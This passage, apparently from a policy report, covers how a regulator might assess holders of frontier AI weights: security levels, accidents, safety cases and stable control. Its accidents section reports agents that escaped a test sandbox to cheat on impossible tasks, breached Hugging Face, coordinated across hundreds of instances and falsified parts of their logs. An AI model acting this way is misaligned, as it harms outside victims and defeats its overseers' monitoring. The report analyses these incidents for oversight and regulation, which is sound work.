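Insiders have also taken material other than weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, Thiergart (2025) cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She used the case to show that even a company with a strong reputation for security can lose valuable material to an employee.

Publicly known thefts are a poor measure of how often theft happens. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by skilled attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. An applicant with no known thefts may have good security, or it may have failed to detect a theft.

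### What the law requires and where developers stand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 to help show that they comply. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and protect their unreleased weights accordingly. The Code applies the idea of marginal risk by exempting models that are less capable than one anyone can already download.

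California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It sets no minimum standard for that protection. Its clause on stolen weights makes a theft reportable only if it results in death or injury, so a regulator relying on that clause might learn of a theft too late to act. Because both laws are written for developers, a licence for any other holder should set out that holder's security duties and require it to report a theft as soon as it suspects one.

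Developers' own accounts mostly describe the security work they have done. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth to protect its weights, and that its new protections were not meant to stop states that specifically targeted it. It has more recently reported finding and fixing over 18,000 security issues, which shows a great deal of work but not how many issues remain. OpenAI announced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for Astra. RAND recommends both measures, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether they amount to SL3 or SL4.

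Outside estimates are scarce. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no one had published it. She also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three years, so she has unusual access but also a cause to promote. Her guess is old for such a fast-moving field, but it fits Anthropic's position in 2026 that it could not commit alone to the near-SL4 security it recommended for the whole industry.

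RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND recommended developing a sealed device that would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but could never output the weights. A year later, Thiergart was still asking whether a developer could serve a model at all under SL5.

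Thiergart doubted that developers could simply copy how governments protect secrets. Security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and few of them would move to a remote site beside a data centre. Strictly dividing information between teams would slow research too much. She proposed adapting government methods where possible and making the systems radically simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in.

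### Whether any defence can stop a determined state

Some security experts think this effort is futile against the strongest attackers. A model in daily use must run on machines that people maintain and connect to customers. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

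A defence can be worth having even if it eventually fails. By RAND's definitions, forcing an attacker to mount a top-priority operation instead of a standard one raises the budget ceiling from $10 million to $1 billion. Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, so the attacker must also give up another target. The added cost is smaller than those figures suggest, since states reuse tools and access they have already paid for. Delaying theft also helps. If a freely available model will match the protected one within a year, a defence that holds for a year provides most of the benefit of one that never fails. Thiergart similarly thinks strong containment can buy time and make attacks much more expensive, even if it doesn't last forever.

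The objection is convincing against any promise that a state will never get the weights, but much weaker against SL3, because a criminal or terrorist group lacks a state's budget, legal powers and network of agents. The level a regulator demands should therefore depend on which thief would do the most damage with the model. If the main danger is that a small group could build a weapon, SL3 keeps out most such groups, although a state that stole the weights might still lose them or pass them on. If the main danger is that a hostile state would use the model in cyberattacks, SL3 offers little protection, so the regulator should require at least SL4 and approve the holder only if the regulator can accept some chance of theft by one of the most capable states.

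Thiergart adds that security will still matter if a rival country catches up, because the rival would then have more reason to sabotage the leading models than to steal them. RAND's levels deal only with theft, but some of the same measures, such as frequently comparing software with a trusted copy, also help detect tampering.

### Protecting research insights

A holder that keeps its weights safe can still lose the knowledge needed to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which works out to a nearly threefold reduction each year.

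A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A small criminal group would usually gain more from the weights. A state or rival company with its own data centres might prefer the method, and a thief who can't use the method may be able to sell it.

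Insights are harder to contain than weights because the same training recipe may exist in code, in a design document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation, so a limit on outgoing data, which works against the theft of a one-terabyte file, would not stop them from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including six that are specific to insights, such as drawing information out of an employee in casual talk. The 20 experts they consulted considered human intelligence gathering the most serious category. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

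The study sets out five insight security levels, which add to the levels for weights. The central principle is to divide knowledge so that no one person can give away all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with their own access lists, and the fourth uses encryption to separate them. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and staff may have to live on site and accept travel restrictions.

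Such rules are disruptive in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas. The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worth the disruption. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights should stay secret, but they accept that an organisation might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

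An applicant that only wants to run an existing model can avoid most of this burden. It needs the weights, the architecture and the software to run them, but not the training code, the data recipes or the developer's plans. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them, but a developer that supplies only what the applicant needs still limits what a thief could learn from that holder.

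## Judging whether a holder can prevent and stop accidents

A holder can cause harm with its own copy of the weights even if no one steals them. An accident here means harm that the holder did not intend, caused by the model or by how someone ran it. This excludes deliberate misuse by insiders but includes a model breaking into a stranger's computers while trying to pass a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

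### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, models that act through tools over many steps, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

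Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but named no developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, which turned up Hugging Face login credentials on July 20. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

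The alert came eight days after the break-in began, though disclosure followed quickly, within two days. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

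Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI blocked the evaluation on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on July 25. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it intended to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

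Outsiders have checked part of this account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

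The researchers took no payment and saw about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers also had so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did but very little evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigations to go further, tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether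 the developer's remedies address the causes.

### The other incidents and pauses of 2026

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach therefore became public about three months or more after it happened. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal in June became public only in September, at least two months later.

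These intervals run from the event to the announcement, so they combine the time a developer took to notice with the time it took to tell anyone. A regulator needs to know when the developer noticed as well as when it reported, because a long interval can mean that its monitoring was poor or that it withheld a warning from people who could have used it.

News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the incidents behind that pause, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI therefore had another containment failure after it began tightening its controls.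 Anthropic's six-week delay to its next large training run should be judged separately, since the company says it decided on the delay independently of any incident.

### What to ask of an applicant

An applicant should test the model before use, in the set-up it will run in. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that a good result from the developer's product is weak evidence of how a bare copy of the weights will behave. Tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured.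 OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

The tests themselves can be dangerous. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that had no honest way to succeed kept looking for ways to cheat. An assessor should ask whether the applicant checks its tests for impossible tasks and rewards a model for stopping and reporting the problem.

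Containment has to stop the model from getting out as well as outsiders from getting in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models constantly try to escape containment. An applicant that wants its agents online should have to justify each connection.

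To judge detection, the assessor should find out which runs the monitors cover. OpenAI had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on the evaluations involved in the July incident. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though the company had by then studied the incident closely and knew what to look for. An applicant should also store its logs where the model cannot alter them, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

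A holder's staff need the authority to halt a run. OpenAI's response failed on this point in June, even though the alarm had worked and people had investigated it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how leading developers' policies set conditions for halting development, but a policy does not help much if the person on duty thinks a run should continue until someone proves it dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An assessor can test such a rule with an unannounced drill. The holder also has to know where every copy is running. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything using the model family involved, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

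After an accident, the holder should promptly tell the victims first, because an intruder may still be in their systems. A licence could require the holder to warn them within hours, tell the regulator within a day or two and publish once the immediate danger has passed. Victims also need tools to investigate. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that frontier models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's first attempts to analyse the attack, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, but the episode counts in favour of open weights, because a victim cannot wait to be vetted in the middle of an attack.

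The last requirement is money. If an accident has probability p and does damage D, a firm with assets A expects to pay at most

p × min(D, A)

because bankruptcy wipes out the rest. A firm with $100 million that runs a 1% yearly risk of a $10 billion accident imposes an expected cost of $100 million a year on others and faces only $1 million of it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and it weakens a small firm's incentive to take care as well as leaving victims unpaid. Insurance, a deposit or a guarantee from a richer parent company can narrow the gap. A state has the money but may claim immunity from lawsuits, so it should agree in advance to a way of paying foreign victims.

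### How to read a record of accidents

By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had worse public records than almost any applicant a regulator is likely to see. It would be a mistake to conclude that they are the least safe. The number of accidents a holder reports is roughly

reported accidents = use × true rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one holder reports eight accidents in four million hours of agent use and another reports two in one million hours. Both have a reported rate of two accidents per million hours. If the first finds and discloses 80% of its accidents and the second only 20%, their true rates are 2.5 and 10 per million hours, so the second holder's rate is four times the first's.

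A regulator cannot observe the last two shares directly, but it can check who first noticed each accident. A holder that usually finds its own accidents probably detects a larger share of them than one that usually learns of them from its victims. In July, for example, Hugging Face had published its account of an accident before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The regulator can also have testers stage harmless violations and count how many the holder catches.

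A newcomer's clean record is also weak evidence, in this case because it covers too few runs. If each run has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, another 100,000 runs would lead to 300 accidents on average.

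That calculation assumes the runs are independent, but in July they were not. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% quickly joined in. A thousand clean runs of single agents would not have revealed this risk.

Published figures do not yet allow a fair comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident records, because there is no agreed definition of an incident and nobody has calculated both companies' incident rates using the same measure of use. OpenAI has asked for common severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Until those exist, a regulator should count late disclosure and repeated failures of the same kind against an applicant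 more heavily than the number of incidents it reports, because penalizing the number would discourage holders from reporting incidents.

### Whether good management is enough

Everything so far assumes that a well-run organisation can keep accidents rare. Sociologists and political scientists have debated that assumption for forty years, mostly in the context of nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

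Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people manage them, because they are both highly interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design and don't require unusual incompetence.

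Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin developed high-reliability theory at Berkeley by studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that constantly do hazardous work but have few disasters. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backup systems and people, continual training, and authority for those closest to the danger. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck may suspend operations, and must do so on seeing a hazard.

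Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the history to support high-reliability theory, since no accidental nuclear war had occurred, but he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made that alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. The danger came from a safety device, and Sagan argued that backups often make a system more complex and its operators more complacent. He also found that organisations learned poorly from close calls, because people had reasons to hide or reinterpret them.

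The effect of backups is easy to see with numbers. If three layers of containment each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Add a 2% chance that one shared flaw opens all three, and the figure becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1%

which is about 21 times as high. A fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly help.

High-reliability theory predicts that accidents will become rare if a holder of weights trains its staff, lets them stop a run and studies each failure. Perrow's theory predicts that new monitors and repairs will remove the cause of the last accident, but unexpected combinations will produce the next one. Sagan would add that warnings will fail to reach the people who need them. The July 5 incident at OpenAI fits his prediction well, because the leaders handling it did not know the significance of messages that another team had seen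 in May. The agents' return three days after the incident fits Perrow's prediction.

Still, good management has a better chance of preventing accidents at a research cluster than at a reactor, because a cluster is easier to stop. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, whereas stopping an evaluation only causes delay and expense. A holder willing to accept that can keep its operations loosely coupled. A hospital or power grid that depends on a model for minute-by-minute decisions has much less freedom to stop. High-reliability theory and Perrow's theory are both hard to refute, because a long record without accidents is compatible with a rare but inevitable disaster. It makes sense to use high-reliability theory to choose among applicants and Perrow's to limit what any of them may do, for example by capping how many agents run at once and what they can access.

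### Safety cases

A regulator can ask an applicant to put all this into a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it. The applicant has to explain why its controls are enough for the particular model and site, and the reviewer can challenge each step of the argument.

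An applicant might claim, for instance, that its staff would stop a runaway agent before it did serious harm. The claim holds only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

The applicant can use drills to show how quickly it responds, but it is harder to show how much time it would have before harm occurs. In July, about two and a half days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the first break-in at Hugging Face, which would leave ample time to meet a 30-minute rule. A more capable model might need only an hour, so the applicant would have to measure again for each new model.

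OpenAI took up the idea in guidelines published on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would justify continued frontier training through alignment training (teaching a model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. The guidelines include tamper-proof records and automatic pauses, but they cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not make safety cases a binding requirement, calling them "an aspirational north star" and conceding that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds,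 but left open who would enforce this.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that writes and approves its own case while competitors are catching up is at least as tempted to do the same. The regulator should therefore appoint reviewers whom the applicant does not pay, and have the applicant state in advance which observations would invalidate the case and require stopping the model. An obvious example is an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test.

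## Judging whether control of the holder is stable

An applicant's security and its safety case depend on the people who run it today, but a holder may keep its copy of the weights for years. A takeover, bankruptcy or coup can give control of that copy to someone the regulator never assessed. The regulator therefore has to ask who is likely to control the weights in five years and whether the applicant's promises will bind them.

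### Legal and practical control of a firm

A company's charter usually determines who appoints the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive, but they may be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and main supplier of computing power, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

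OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that his company had all the intellectual property rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. An assessor should therefore check not only who owns the shares, but also who could hire away the staff, who could cut off the computing power, and who already has a licence to the models.

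### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market listing in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The buyers got little control because two special shares outweigh theirs, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Class F share, which seven co-founders hold through a company called Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors.

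The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If all the other shares voting have V votes between them, it counts as

F = V × 0.501 / 0.499 ≈ 1.004 × V

so Anthropic can issue new shares without weakening the founders' control. They own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Any four of the seven can decide how the share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

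Founder control of Anthropic will probably last five years. Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* explains that this control starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. The company then waits 450 days and takes back the share that gives the founders control, without payment. Five of the seven founders would have to leave first. If each had a one-in-four chance of leaving within five years, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least five would be about 1.3%. But they may not act independently, since they left OpenAI as a group in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

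Anthropic's trust is supposed to represent the public's interest as well as the shareholders', and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove the Class T directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They also do not set strategy. To stop a reckless project, they would have to find directors willing to stop it and replace any who refused.

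The trust can also lose its majority when a seat becomes empty. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that Anthropic announced a trust-appointed majority in April 2026, but a resignation in May left the trust's appointees with three of six seats. He counted only three trustees and thought they were better placed to judge foreign policy and economic disruption than loss of control over AI.

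The trust's rules can change too. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman worried that a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite them. The listing changed who votes, but the worry remains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters through a separate class of share, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If his reading is right, the trust protects Anthropic from outside investors much better than it restrains the founders.

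According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when the Anthropic founders' share lapses, the trust keeps its seats and the directors move to staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the whole board. A regulator can reasonably expect control of Anthropic to be stable, but it should assess the founders as the people in control and treat the trust as a secondary check.

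### What the OpenAI Foundation can compel

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, has more direct powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for OpenAI's restructuring, gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the business's directors and the right to remove them. The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

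The approval right over asset sales may not fully protect the weights. If OpenAI licensed a partner to hold a copy, it would still have the original, so it could argue that it had sold nothing. A licence for the weights should mention copies.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony but found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't sit on the board of the business. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but had not named one as of September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

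Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His claim is too strong, given that the committee has delayed models twice. But most of the people who would have to overrule the business also help to run it, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

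The Foundation's board can also decide to give up its special shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control. That gives the attorney general time to hire experts and go to court, but the memorandum does not explicitly grant a veto. The notice period may matter soon, since OpenAI could list its shares in 2027.

### Promises that a firm can rewrite

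A firm can drop a commitment while the same people remain in charge. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

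Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. RAND's doubts about SL5 support the last point. The argument about competitors is also reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Keeping the promise had come to require a greater sacrifice, and nobody outside the company could force Anthropic to keep it.

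OpenAI's record is similar. It was supposed to add safeguards for Critical models to its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain observes that Astra reached it before they were added. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new document, but that document omits some of the old one's stricter promises, such as stopping development once a model reaches a Critical level. Firms have a reason to write weaker rules if a law punishes them only for breaking their own.

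The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less force. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, let an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

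Anthropic and OpenAI already had board-level safety committees, so the outside auditor is the larger addition for them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, which lets each company choose an auditor it is comfortable with. No court or agency can enforce the accord. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), though the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

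OpenAI's agreement with California is a better example for a regulator to follow. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. An applicant that means to keep its promises should be willing to put them in a licence or contract on similar terms, with a clause that binds whoever takes over the applicant.

### Weights in a bankruptcy

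When a firm goes bankrupt, its weights become an asset that a court can sell to pay creditors. Bankruptcy is easiest to imagine for a small firm, but the big developers have also made large financial commitments. The Tech Portal reported that at the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases. About $70 billion of that was due within a year, which its cash could cover. Paying the rest depends on future revenue or money from investors, and third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion.

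The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with the genetic data of about 15 million customers among its most valuable assets. Several states objected to a sale without the customers' consent. A court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, after she outbid a drug company. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policies. If a holder of frontier weights went bankrupt, the highest bidder could be a firm that the regulator had already refused, and the court would mainly be concerned with repaying creditors. Security engineers may also leave in the months before a sale, when a bribe would most tempt those who stay.

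### Succession, soldiers and courts

A state's constitution specifies who takes power next, but the assessor has to judge whether officials and soldiers would obey it. Useful evidence includes whether governments that lost recent elections left office on time, whether the armed forces take orders from civilians, and whether leaders have complied with court rulings they disliked. The risk that a lawful government abuses a model is separate from stability, which concerns whether that government will remain in power.

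South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators voted to lift the order within hours, the troops withdrew, and democratic government survived. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. An assessor looking at the country's wealth and decades of elections would probably not have expected such a crisis.

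If another country hosts the weights, its politics also matter. The United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs at İncirlik air base in Turkey. During the failed coup of July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to the base and arrested its Turkish commander.

### How well instability measures predict coups

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators include a yearly score for political stability, built from surveys and expert ratings. The score combines the risk of a coup with the risk of terrorism and other political violence, and it is based on people's expectations, which can be wrong. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, still classed Mali as "Free" when soldiers overthrew its president in March 2012. Freedom House never meant its ratings to forecast coups, but a regulator might easily use them that way.

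The statistical model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable two years ahead with over 80% accuracy, on data from 1955 to 2003. It used regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination. The model was built to predict several kinds of crisis, including civil wars and collapses of democracy, so its accuracy for coups alone may differ. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) found that poverty and previous coups both make a coup more likely.

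An accuracy of 80% is less helpful than it sounds, because coups are rare. Suppose that 3 of 150 countries will have a coup attempt next year, and that a model flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 2.4 countries correctly and 29.4 wrongly on average, so only

2.4 / (2.4 + 29.4) ≈ 7.5%

of the flagged countries have an attempt. Refusing all of them would exclude many harmless applicants. A low score is more reassuring, but most states that could afford to run a frontier model at scale are rich enough to get one, so the models hardly help a regulator choose between them. The assessor then has to rely on judgement about particular institutions. Even a 3% yearly chance of losing stable government adds up to 14% over five years.

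### The Soviet weapons left outside Russia

The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a state breaking up while it held dangerous technology. When it dissolved in December 1991, roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine and 1,400 in Kazakhstan, and Belarus had 81 missiles with one warhead each. There were also thousands of smaller tactical weapons. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes how the three new states came to give up these weapons.

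The military moved the tactical weapons to Russia first and finished by May 1992. That month the three states signed the Lisbon Protocol, in which they agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine held out longest, and in 1993 its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons and wanted compensation and security guarantees. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, and in December it received written security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. The United States paid for much of the transport and dismantling through the Nunn-Lugar programme. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

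Moscow kept control of the launch codes throughout, so Ukraine could not fire the missiles on its soil. Ukraine would have needed time and money to replace the codes and maintain the warheads itself, so the negotiators could take years. They could also keep count of the weapons, because inspectors could check that a silo was empty or that workers had cut up a bomber, and a warhead sent to Russia by train was no longer in Ukraine.

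Almost none of this would apply to model weights. If a state that held frontier weights split in two, both successors could keep complete, working copies. Either could accept compensation, hand over its drives and keep another copy. A hidden copy would remain usable because weights do not decay or need special materials. A thief could copy the weights in minutes, while the warheads took nearly five years to remove.

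Two parts of the Soviet case are still useful. Encryption keys held outside the country could play the role of the launch codes, provided nobody has extracted a decrypted copy. Large data centres can also be counted, so an agreement could limit how many copies a successor state runs at scale, though not how many it stores. A future holder may demand more than Ukraine did, because Russia broke the Budapest assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022.

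### Conditions an assessor can impose

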